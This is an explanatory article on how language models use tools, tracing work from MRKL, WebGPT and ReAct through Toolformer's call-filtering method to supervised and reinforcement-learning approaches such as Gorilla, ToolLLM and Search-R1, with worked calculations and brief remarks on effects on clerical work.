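# Tool use by language models and its effects on work

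## What a tool call is and why language models need tools

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Chatbots and coding assistants run on this operation. In tool use, the model writes a request for another program, such as a search engine, a calculator or a booking system. The host program, which is ordinary software around the model, runs that other program and adds the result to the text the model is predicting from.

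Language models need tools because their predictions depend only on their parameters and their context. The parameters are numbers set during training and fixed afterward, and the context is the text the model is currently given. If a fact is in neither, the model can only guess, and the guess will usually read as fluently as a correct answer.

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the company AI21 Labs, gives two examples, both still valid, of information that a language model lacks without tools. The exchange rate between the dollar and the Moroccan dirham changes after training ends, so no trained model contains today's rate. A company's list of clients is in a private database and was never in the training text. Models also need tools to take actions, since a model without them can write "your flight is booked" but cannot book the flight.

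Arithmetic is a different sort of weakness, because more training can keep reducing it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, added two-digit numbers without error, but according to figures quoted by Karpas and colleagues, it got about 80% of three-digit sums right, 26% of four-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums. Later models calculate far better, but *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) still lists adding numbers among the simple things at which language models are often unreliable. More training can't supply tomorrow's exchange rate, however, so models need tools for reasons other than poor arithmetic.

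### What counts as a tool

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, define a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its inputs. Hallinan and colleagues write the same idea as a tuple:

t = (n, d, p, e)

Here n is the tool's name, d a description of what it does, p the parameters it accepts (its inputs, not the model's own parameters) and e the function that executes. The model receives only n, d and p, so if these are wrong or lack detail, its calls will tend to go wrong too.

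Wang and colleagues sort tools by what they do. Perception tools fetch information, such as the time or the weather. Action tools change something, for instance by posting to a website. Computation tools compute a result. Many tools belong to more than one group. A database query, for example, can read records, change them and do a calculation.

They also note that tools had added little to translation, summarising, and judging whether a review is positive. The best available tool for these jobs is usually another neural network, often weaker than the model calling it. Tools are useful where ordinary software or a live data source has something the model lacks.

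### One call from start to finish

Suppose someone asks an assistant how much 250 US dollars is in Moroccan dirhams today, and the developer has connected the assistant to a currency tool. The exchange rate below is invented for the example.

1. The host program assembles the model's context. It includes the user's question and an entry for the tool: the name `convert_currency`, the description "converts an amount at the current market rate", and three inputs, namely the amount, the currency to convert from and the currency to convert to.
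2. The model predicts the next tokens as usual. Given that question and that description, a likely continuation is a call: `convert_currency(amount=250, from="USD", to="MAD")`.
3. The host program recognises the call, checks that the inputs are valid and runs the function, which asks a rate service for the latest figure.
4. The function returns `rate: 9.20, converted: 2300.00`, and the host program adds this line to the context.
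5. The model continues from the longer text and writes: "At today's rate of 9.20, 250 US dollars is 2,300 Moroccan dirhams."

Hallinan and colleagues put the loop formally. Given a query q and a set of tools T, the model M samples a sequence s from

P_M(s | q, (n₁, d₁, p₁), …, (nₖ, dₖ, pₖ)).

If s contains a call c = ⟨nᵢ, args⟩, the host program computes r = eᵢ(args), and the model then samples its continuation s′ from P_M(s′ | q, T, c, r). If the first result isn't enough, the model can make more calls before it writes an answer. The calls don't change the model itself; they only give it more text to condition on. It therefore retains nothing afterwards, and in a new conversation it has to call the tool again to get the rate.

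The model never runs a tool itself. In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide for developers, the application runs it, and in Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* course, the application first inspects and validates each request. A developer can therefore make the application refuse a call, log it or hold it until a person approves. Such a check is very important for a payment but not worth adding for a currency lookup.

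*Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), a survey mostly by researchers at Meta, uses the term "augmented language model" for a language model that has reasoning skills and can use tools. Such a model may still work by predicting missing tokens. The survey defines reasoning as breaking a complex task into simpler subtasks, and concedes that it isn't fully understood whether models really reason or just produce extra text that makes the right answer more likely. It defines acting as calling a tool that affects the virtual or physical world and observing the result. It says there is seemingly no difference, as far as the model's output goes, between writing Python code that solves a sum and code that moves a robotic arm. This is why one mechanism can serve both for looking things up and for doing office work.

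### The forerunners

Most of the pieces of tool use appeared within about a year, before Toolformer, the 2023 model that learned to call tools largely from its own trial calls. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser with commands to search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, or quote a passage for later use as a reference. The command format was new to GPT-3, so people first recorded about 6,000 demonstrations. Judges preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. WebGPT mainly added a chain of actions, in which each step depends on the page the last one opened, and sources that a reader can check.

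*LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google dialogue model that uses tools during a conversation. The model first drafts a reply, then checks the claims in it using a calculator, a translator and a search system. In one example, the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the search returns 35, and the model rewrites the sentence. The model chooses between looking something up and answering by predicting the first word of its output, which determines whether the host software sends the rest to the tools or to the user.

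Karpas and colleagues, in the MRKL paper (pronounced "miracle"), proposed a router that passes each request to the "expert" module that suits it, such as a currency converter. To test this with a calculator, they trained a model to extract the numbers and the operation from a question. After training only on single-digit sums, it handled additions of up to nine digits without error. But a model trained on numerals got only 16% right when the same kind of question spelled its numbers out as words. Every error came from the model giving the calculator the wrong inputs. A tool therefore moves mistakes from the calculation to the request, where more varied training examples can reduce them. The model trained on spelled-out numbers scored about 99% on both numerals and words.

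*TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022) reduced the interface between model and tool to plain text. The model writes the tool's input followed by a marker. When the software detects the marker, it calls the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The method needed few human examples because the model practised on questions with known answers, then trained on the tool calls that had led to correct ones. On a set of real search queries, a model with 220 million parameters and a search tool to find relevant documents outscored a model with 3 billion parameters and no tool.

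Program-aided models divide the work further. The model is prompted to turn a word problem into a short Python program, and Python calculates the answer. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes its intermediate steps in words and does the arithmetic itself. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the program-aided method solved 72.0% and chain-of-thought solved 65.6%. The researchers then replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The program-aided method solved 61.2% of these harder versions, and chain-of-thought solved 23.1%.

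Gao and colleagues examined whether large numbers disrupted the model's reasoning or only its arithmetic. They compared 25 pairs of chain-of-thought answers, and in 16 of them the written steps were nearly identical with and without the large number. In most cases the model's plan was unaffected but its arithmetic was wrong, which is the situation where a tool helps most.

### ReAct: alternating thought and action

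In PAL's experiments, the model wrote its whole program before any of it ran. That doesn't work when the second step depends on what the first one finds. In *ReAct* (short for "reason" and "act"), Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had the model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and reading an observation, which is the text the action returns.

At step t, an agent has a context cₜ, made up of everything it has observed and done so far, and chooses an action from a set A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. An action from L is called a thought. It changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), which is useful because the model conditions every later prediction on that context.

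Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions for answering questions: search for a Wikipedia article and get its first five sentences, look up a phrase within the article, or finish with an answer. If asked which of two magazines is older, the model writes that it should find both founding dates, then searches for the first magazine and finds 1844. It notes the year, searches for the second magazine and finds 1989. It then writes that 1844 comes before 1989 and finishes with the first magazine as its answer. If the first search had found no article, the model could have proposed another spelling in its next thought.

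ReAct's early results were mixed, though it later became famous. The table compares ReAct with prompts that allowed only reasoning or only action, all run on the same model, Google's PaLM.

| Task | Reasoning only | Action only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles), exact answers | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| FEVER (checking claims), accuracy | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
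| ALFWorld (text game set in a household), success with best prompt | – | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop (simulated online shop), success | – | 30.1% | 40.0% |

On HotpotQA, plain reasoning did slightly better than ReAct. Yao and colleagues read 200 of the answers to find out why. Among the failures they examined, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of those from the reasoning-only prompt and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating the same step, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful. The best scores on both question sets came from combining the methods, with one taking over when the other failed or gave inconsistent answers.

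A sharper objection to ReAct comes from *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), which retested the method in sequential tasks such as ALFWorld. The paper attributes the performance to close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, not to the interleaved thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms disrupted the results. This is a strong objection to ReAct as a prompting technique but a weaker one to the loop itself, because developers can train a model to follow the loop instead of relying on a few examples. Yao and colleagues found early evidence of this when they fine-tuned a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters on just 3,000 successful runs, and it beat every prompting method they tried on the 62-billion version.

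Agents still work this way. Hallinan and colleagues record their agents' runs as alternating reasoning steps, tool calls and observations. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on industrial 3D printing, explains ReAct in the same terms as Yao and colleagues.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists describe a job as a bundle of tasks, which helps explain how tool calls affect work. Machines usually take on particular tasks rather than a whole occupation at once. The effect on the job depends on which tasks they take on and what the person does with the time saved.

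A clerk who handles a company's foreign invoices looks up exchange rates, enters amounts in the ledger, writes to suppliers about missing details and settles disputes over what the company owes. A model that can only produce text might draft the letters. With a currency tool and permission to write to the ledger, it could also look up the rates and enter the amounts. Economists call such a transfer of tasks from people to machines displacement, and it lowers the demand for labour in those tasks.

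The letters may stay with the clerk but take a third of the time. There are also new tasks, such as reviewing the entries that the model flagged as doubtful or deciding how large a payment it may make without approval. Whether the company ends up with fewer clerks depends on how the three effects balance and on how many more invoices it chooses to process once each one costs less to handle.

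## How Toolformer taught itself to call tools

Before 2023, teaching a model to call tools required data prepared for the purpose. WebGPT needed recordings of people browsing, and TALM needed questions with known answers. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) needed only ordinary web text and a handful of written examples for each tool. They had a language model insert tool calls into existing text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the next few words easier for the model to predict. Then they trained the model on the text with those calls included.

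Nobody has to label which calls are useful, because the method can check each call against the text that follows it. Suppose a web page gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. If a call just before that figure returns "6,853 km", the model will predict the figure better with the call than without it. But this measures agreement with the page rather than truth, so if the page had the length wrong, a tool that returned the right one would look useless.

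### From plain text to training examples

The procedure starts with a large collection of plain text and a model, M, that can already continue text but has not been trained to use tools.

1. For each tool, a person writes a short prompt. It tells M to add calls to a text and shows a few texts with calls already in place. In one example for the question-answering tool, the call `QA("Who manufactures Coca-Cola?")` comes just before the company's name.
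2. The software puts a new text at the end of the prompt. At each position i in that text, M gives some probability pᵢ to the token that opens a call. The software keeps the positions where pᵢ is above a sampling threshold τ_s, normally 0.05, up to a maximum of five per text.
3. At each of these positions, M writes up to five candidate calls.
4. The software executes every candidate. The result has to be a single piece of text, but it can come from a script, a search index or another neural network.
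5. A filter discards the calls whose results don't help M predict what follows.
6. The software inserts the surviving calls and their results into the original texts. M then trains on these texts by predicting each next token, just as in its original training.

Timo Schick, the paper's first author, estimated in Arize AI's podcast interview *Toolformer* that between 90% and 99% of the calls from step 3 were useless, depending on the tool. M can copy the form of a call from a few examples, but at this stage it can't identify where a call would help. The procedure therefore deliberately samples far too many calls and relies on the filter to remove the bad ones.

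### The filter

For a call at position i, the filter computes a weighted loss over the tokens that follow in the real text:

Lᵢ(z) = −Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p_M(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), for j = i, …, n

Here xⱼ is the token at position j, n is the last position, and z is whatever the software puts in front of the text. A lower loss means M gave more probability to the actual next words. The weights w are 1 for the token right after the call, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the next four, and zero after that. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3, makes them add up to 1. Since only five tokens count, a call can lower the loss only if it comes right before the words it helps predict.

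During this test, the call goes at the front of the text instead of at position i, because M hasn't yet been trained on texts with calls in the middle. A call there would make the following words harder to predict, whatever it contained.

The filter compares the loss with the call and its result, L⁺, to a baseline, L⁻:

L⁺ = Lᵢ(call with its result)

L⁻ = min(Lᵢ(nothing), Lᵢ(call without its result))

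It keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ_f, where τ_f is the filtering threshold, 1.0 for most tools.

The baseline includes both the text with no call and the text with a call but no result, because the wording of a call can help M by itself. In slides about the paper, Schick and colleagues use the sentence "Pittsburgh is known as the Steel City." M's loss on the last words is 2.5 with no call. It falls to 2.1 when M is given only the question "What other name is Pittsburgh known by?", presumably because the question indicates that a nickname is coming. With the answer included, it falls to 0.8. The filter counts the call's benefit as 2.1 − 0.8 = 1.3, which excludes the 0.4 that came from the question alone.

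### One call that passes and one that fails

This example uses a sentence from the paper, "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", but all the probabilities are invented. The candidate position is just before "29", and the five tokens that count are "29", "%", ")", "passed" and "the". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a call changes only the probability M gives to "29", and that the other four tokens have fixed probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60.

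With no call, M gives "29" a probability of 0.02. Using natural logarithms, the loss is

(1 × 3.91 + 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 0.51) / 3 = 1.54

The table repeats the calculation for two candidate calls, each with and without its result.

| Text in front of the sentence | Probability of "29" (invented) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 1.54 |
| `Calculator(400 / 1400)` without its result | 0.04 | 1.31 |
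| `Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29` | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| `Calculator(0.29 * 1400)` without its result | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| `Calculator(0.29 * 1400) → 406` | 0.55 | 0.43 |

For the division, L⁻ is the smaller of 1.54 and 1.31, so the reduction is 1.31 − 0.27 = 1.04. The call passes.

The multiplication is a bad call because its input already contains the number it is supposed to help M predict. M can write such a call because the prompt includes the whole sentence, even the part after the call. Seeing 0.29 in the call's input helps M almost as much as seeing the result too, so L⁻ is 0.46, the reduction is 0.03, and the call fails. If the baseline were only the text with no call, the reduction would be about 1.1 and the call would pass. The finished model can't look ahead when it writes new text, so training it on calls like this one would teach it to call the tool only when it already had the answer.

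The threshold is high. The first token carries a third of the weight, so a call that affects only that token must multiply its probability by e³, or about 20, to reduce the loss by 1.0. That is impossible if M already gave the token more than a 5% chance. The filter therefore tends to reject calls for information M can already predict, and it would select different calls for a different model. Schick's example in the interview was Joe Biden's birthplace, which GPT-3 may be able to produce without a tool but a smaller model may have to look up.

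Schick and colleagues print several real calls with their scores. A call for the length of the Nile scored 2.08. Another scored −0.02 because it divided 85 patients by 23, although the 23 in the text was a percentage. The scores are sometimes misleading. A Wikipedia search inserted in an advertising line about a "fast train to success" returned a pop song from 1971 but scored 0.92. A calendar call that gave an April date just before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" scored only 0.33. With the threshold at 1.0, the filter would reject both, though Schick and colleagues judged the calendar call useful.

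### What the trained model could do

Schick and colleagues applied the procedure to GPT-J, an openly available model with 6.7 billion parameters, using text from a collection of web pages called CCNet. They gave it five tools: a calculator, a calendar that returns the current date, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator into English, and a question-answering language model with access to documents. Fine-tuning used at most 25,000 examples per tool. It took about 0.1% of the computation used for GPT-J's original training, according to an estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

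The test prompts contained no worked examples, so the finished model, Toolformer, had to choose a tool without being shown how. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Toolformer, the original GPT-J, and GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer with calls switched off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
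| MAWPS (arithmetic word problems) | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Dateset (questions about dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Natural Questions (questions from Google users) | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

On the arithmetic tests, Toolformer used the calculator for 97.9% of the problems and scored well over twice as high as GPT-3. It still outperformed GPT-J with tool calls switched off, though by less. Schick and colleagues suspect that training on so many calculations and their results had improved the model's own arithmetic. GPT-3 might have scored higher with more room to write out intermediate steps, but the scoring generally took the first number in the output as the answer.

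The factual tests gave opposite results, probably mainly because they allowed different tools. On T-REx, Toolformer used the question-answering system for 98.1% of the statements. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Schick and colleagues switched that system off because it would have made the tests too easy, so Toolformer relied on Wikipedia search. The search engine often returned poor matches, while GPT-3 had far more facts stored in its parameters. The T-REx score therefore reflects the facts available through the question-answering system at least as much as those GPT-J had learned, and comparing GPT-J's 6.7 billion parameters with GPT-3's 175 billion leaves that system out.

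Translation helped less. The researchers gave the model an English paragraph and a question in one of six other languages. Toolformer scored higher in every language when it could call tools than when calls were switched off. For some languages, though, the extra training on CCNet had lowered the score by more than the translator raised it. In Arabic, for instance, Toolformer got 3.7% right and the original GPT-J got 8.2%.

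Adding calls to the training text, while leaving the original words intact, did not measurably harm Toolformer's ordinary text prediction. This is usually measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the real text. Schick and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-J on the same web text without any calls. Its perplexity was 10.5 on unseen CCNet pages and 10.3 on Wikipedia text. Toolformer, with calls switched off, had the same perplexity on both.

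The benefit of tools depended on model size. The researchers repeated the training with three of the tools on four smaller models from the GPT-2 family, which have between 124 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Tools began to help only at about 775 million parameters. Below that size, models did about as well without tools, except that Wikipedia search helped some of them. This threshold was specific to those models and that training data. Google's *FunctionGemma* (2025) has only 270 million parameters, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy on a set of phone commands, such as adding a contact or turning on the flashlight, from 58% to 85%. Choosing from a fixed list of phone functions is easier than deciding where in any text a tool might help, but FunctionGemma shows that a very small model can learn to write correct calls.

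### More calls, worse calibration

Toolformer's scores depend on a change to decoding, the step that picks tokens from the model's predictions. The standard method in these tests was to always take the most probable token. With this method, Toolformer called a tool for 40.3% of the T-REx statements but only 8.5% of the questions in WebQuestions, another factual test. Schick and colleagues therefore made it start a call whenever the token that opens a call was among the ten most probable. They also allowed only one call per input, so that the model couldn't get stuck calling tools without answering.

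Forcing more calls raised the share of inputs with a call to 98.1% on T-REx and 100% on WebQuestions. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5% on T-REx and from 19.3% to 26.3% on WebQuestions. Ordinary decoding had therefore already provided most of the benefit on T-REx, while nearly all of the benefit on WebQuestions came from forcing more calls.

The ten-token rule raised Toolformer's accuracy by making it call a tool almost every time, but the model lost most of its calibration, which here means its ability to tell when a call was worth making. Under ordinary decoding, it scored 44.3% on the T-REx statements it chose to answer without a tool, compared with 34.9% on all the statements when calls were switched off. The statements it chose to answer without a tool were therefore easier for it than average. Under the ten-token rule, it scored just 22.5% on the few statements it still answered that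 way.

### Limits and their causes

Toolformer can't use one tool's result as the input to another. The software generated each tool's calls independently, so no training text contains a call that builds on an earlier one. Toolformer was also limited to one call per input, which would have ruled out such chains anyway. This hurt its performance on questions about facts that change, such as which club a footballer plays for. The sensible way to answer these questions is to get today's date from the calendar and then ask the question-answering system about that date, but Toolformer used the calendar for only 0.2% of them.

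Toolformer also can't refine a search. A person who gets bad results changes the query or looks further down the list, and WebGPT could do roughly the same. Toolformer's training texts contain queries and their results, but never a poor result followed by a better query. Schick and colleagues think this partly explains why Toolformer trailed GPT-3 on trivia.

The model's use of tools doesn't depend on the time or money a call takes, because the filter's rule contains only losses. A ten-second paid call counts the same as an instant, free one if both reduce the loss equally. Wang and colleagues compared the computation that different methods need at the time of use and found that Toolformer needed more than API-Bank and ToolAlpaca, two later approaches to tool use.

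The method also uses text inefficiently. More than a million documents yielded only 3,680 examples with useful calculator calls, because web pages seldom contain a number that can be calculated from others nearby. This was after Schick and colleagues had selected promising pages, such as those with three numbers close together where one was the sum, difference, product or quotient of the other two. They had also sampled more calls per page and lowered the calculator's filtering threshold to 0.5. A threshold of 1.0 would have left 994 examples, compared with 60,974 for Wikipedia search at the same threshold.

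For office work, a more serious problem is that the method suits only tools that return information. It executes every candidate call, including the 90% or more that are useless, which is harmless with a calculator but not with a tool that pays invoices. A correct action might well fail the filter too, because a message confirming a payment does little to help predict the next words of a web page. Schick said in the interview that the team had deliberately chosen tools where this wasn't an issue, and that tools that change something in the world would need much more care.

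### What survives of the method

Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, place Toolformer early in a shift, over 2023 and 2024, from prompting models to use tools to training them to do so. The makers of later datasets mostly stopped adding tool calls to web text. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), they generated new examples instead, including multi-step solutions and whole dialogues, and some kept only the examples that passed checks on format, execution and meaning.

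Some researchers still let a model produce its own examples but filtered them differently. Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, had a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters answer questions with tools available, and kept the attempts that ended in a correct answer. This improved results by 3.7% on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, but results on three other tests were mixed. A correct final answer is better evidence of a useful call than five well-predicted tokens, but this filter requires questions with known answers, which Toolformer did not need.

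The part of Toolformer that has lasted best is the comparison between a model's predictions with and without a tool's result. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, use it to score each search that a model makes while answering a question:

score = log p(a | documents found) − average of log p(a | random documents)

Here *a* is the known correct answer. The score is a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards the attempts that scored well, whereas Toolformer used its score only to select training text. Liang and colleagues compare real results with random documents because an empty space would differ from real results in length and layout as well as content. Toolformer's call without a result was similarly meant to separate the value of the information from the other effects of adding text.

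With a model of 3 billion parameters, the method averaged 43.0% exact answers over seven tests, 1.6 percentage points more than the best method that rewarded only whole attempts. Unlike a filter, it could teach the model to stop searching altogether if searches that did worse than random documents received the full penalty, so Liang and colleagues cut those penalties to a tenth.

Other researchers applied the comparison to reasoning, with the model's own text in place of the tool's result. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) trained a model to write short rationales in ordinary text that help it predict what comes next. Its score on GSM8K, a school maths test, rose from 5.9% to 10.9% without training on that test. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) rewards a thought by how much it raises the log-probability of the next token, compared with a slightly older copy of the model without the thought.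 This raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average on maths and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary further training on the same text raised it only to 30.9.

The idea of placing calls where they help prediction is also still in use. *AGR* (2026) describes a search system that finds an item by generating its identifier piece by piece. To build the training data, the method compares possible positions for a tool call within the identifier and inserts the call where it best distinguishes the right item from the others.

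Much newer models still struggle to decide when to call a tool. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), four models called a calculator for all or nearly all of a set of multiplication problems, including ones they could solve without it. *CoBRA* (2026) compares a model's reward on the same question with and without tools, then trains the model on the questions where the difference is clear. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a model's internal activity contains a strong signal of whether it needs a tool, even in models that failed completely when told to reason about the need before acting. Software can use that signal to adjust how readily the model calls tools, reducing the number of calls at some loss of accuracy.

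## Training models to use tools by example and by reward

Most training methods since Toolformer start from tasks instead of web pages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on worked solutions and learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the tasks, and training makes the actions from its better attempts more likely.

### Learning from recorded calls

A training example for supervised fine-tuning consists of a request, descriptions of the available tools and a good response. If the request is to convert 250 dollars into dirhams, the response might be the call `convert_currency(amount=250, from="USD", to="MAD")`. Training lowers the loss

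L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | request, tools, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the recorded response. The loss depends only on the probability of that exact wording. If the model tends to list the currencies before the amount, training discourages the habit, although the call would work just as well. The currency code also has no more weight than the punctuation.

Writing thousands of these examples by hand is slow, so two projects from 2023 had stronger models write them. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected the documentation of 1,645 APIs, each of which loads a machine-learning model from a public library. They wrote 18 example requests by hand. GPT-4 then used each API's documentation and three of the examples to write ten requests that the API could satisfy, without naming the API. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the resulting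 pairs of requests and API calls.

Gorilla wrote the correct call for 59% of the requests held out from training for one of the libraries, Torch Hub, compared with 39% for GPT-4. Gorilla invented an API in 7% of its answers and GPT-4 in 37%. But the test requests came from the same generated set as the training requests, so the test probably measured how well Gorilla handled new wordings more than how well it handled new APIs.

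Wrong documents also easily misled Gorilla. Patil and colleagues took a version trained without documentation and gave it whatever document an imperfect search engine returned. Its accuracy fell by 21.5 percentage points on Torch Hub and by 47.6 on another library, HuggingFace. This version had not been trained to use documents or to ignore wrong ones, so the researchers added documentation to the training prompts as well.

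*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) built its examples from API calls that were actually run. The researchers gathered 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and kept the 16,464 that passed their quality checks. ChatGPT wrote nearly 200,000 requests for these APIs, many of which needed several tools, and then tried to carry them out.

With ReAct, ChatGPT completed only 35% of a sample of requests, because it often repeated a bad call or built on an earlier mistake. Qin and colleagues therefore let it abandon a failing approach and return to an earlier step, which raised the figure to 64%. Rerunning ReAct until it had cost as much raised the figure only to 45%. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, ToolLLaMA, on the 126,486 successful solutions.

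ToolLLaMA did no worse with unfamiliar tools than with familiar ones. On requests that needed one tool, it completed 57% when the tool had been in its training data, 61% when the tool was new and 62% when the tool's whole category was new. ChatGPT judged the results and agreed with human judges 87% of the time. However, ToolLLaMA relied heavily on backtracking. With plain ReAct, which doesn't allow backtracking, its average completion rate across all the test groups fell from 67% to 29%.

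Later researchers are usually less positive about imitation. *MATCH* (2026), a paper on reward design, states that imitation generalises poorly to unseen tools and unfamiliar inputs. One likely reason is that an imitating model trains only on situations its teacher encountered. When the model makes a mistake that the teacher seldom made, the context no longer resembles its training data, so its next step is more likely to be wrong too. Discarding the failed solutions probably makes this worse, because those are the ones in which a teacher most often gets stuck.

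A model trained by imitation can also copy the style of a solution without learning how to solve the problem. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on long records of another model's reasoning. It wrote phrases such as "but wait" without reconsidering anything, and then failed to reject an unsuitable tool.

### Learning from scored attempts

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a search engine with no recorded searches at all, only questions and their correct answers. The training repeats these steps:

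1. The software gives the model a question and brief instructions for marking its reasoning, its searches and its final answer.
2. The model writes until it has completed a search query. The software then runs the search on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds the top three passages to the text.
3. The model continues from the longer text. It can search again, up to a limit, or give its answer. If it does neither in the right form, the software inserts a sentence saying that the action was incorrect, and the model tries again.
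4. A scoring program compares the final answer with the correct one. An exact match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens it wrote in good attempts become more likely and those in bad attempts less likely.

The algorithm needs only the score and the probabilities of the model's own tokens, so the tool can be any program. Training doesn't require calculating how a slightly different query would have changed the results.

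Jin and colleagues used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 43.1% exact answers across seven question sets. It averaged 30.4% when the software instead searched once, using the question itself, and gave the model the results. Reinforcement learning without a search engine reached 27.6%. For about the first 100 steps of training, the model's responses got shorter as it dropped filler words. They then grew longer because it searched more often.

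### Why training skips the tool's text

An attempt contains both tokens that the model wrote and tokens that the search engine returned. Jin and colleagues compute the training objective only over the tokens the model wrote. The model still conditions on the retrieved passages, but training doesn't adjust how likely it is to write them.

Suppose a search returns a passage about a magazine's founding and the model then answers correctly. If training treated the passage as the model's own output, it would make the passage's wording more likely too, although the model contributed only the query that retrieved it. Much of the update could go into reproducing Wikipedia text. After a wrong answer, training would make the passage less likely, even though it might be accurate. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% when training skipped the retrieved text and 34.3% when it didn't.

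### Group-relative policy optimisation

How much a model should learn from a score depends on how hard the task was. Success on a question that the model nearly always gets right shouldn't change the model much. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, uses a second neural network to estimate what score to expect. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use a second network. Instead, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

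For n attempts with rewards r₁, …, rₙ, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + η)

where μ is the mean of the rewards, σ = √((1/n) Σ (rᵢ − μ)²) is their standard deviation, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and they score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from it, so each squared difference is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.25 = 0.5. Ignoring η, the advantages are:

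- first attempt: (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1
- second attempt: (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1
- third attempt: (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1
- fourth attempt: (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1

Training makes the model's tokens in the first and fourth attempts more likely and those in the second and third less likely. If only the first attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a success counts for more when it is rare. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

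The algorithm also limits how far one round of training can move the model. Let ρ be the new probability of some text divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is +1, there is nothing more to gain once the text is 1.2 times as likely as before. With an advantage of −1, there is nothing more to gain once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times the old value. Jin and colleagues also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

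All of the model's tokens in an attempt get the same advantage, so a pointless search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the search that found the answer.

GRPO learned faster than PPO in Search-R1, but its reward collapsed when training went on for many steps, so Jin and colleagues preferred PPO. GRPO's final score was slightly higher on three of their four models, but PPO's was much higher on the fourth, at 43.1% against 35.0%.

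### What different rewards encourage

An answer-only reward like Search-R1's lets the model find its own way of using a tool, but it scores a lucky guess as highly as a researched answer. In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) add that such a reward doesn't penalize redundant or irrelevant calls if the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, an attempt that found the necessary evidence scores no higher than one that found nothing.

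Qian and colleagues instead score the calls themselves. An attempt gets 1 point if its required parts appear in the right order. The software then compares the call with a reference call. For a single reference call, it awards up to 1 point for the tool's name, up to 1 for the names of the inputs and 1 for each correct value, and rescales the total:

R = 6 × (points earned / points possible) − 3

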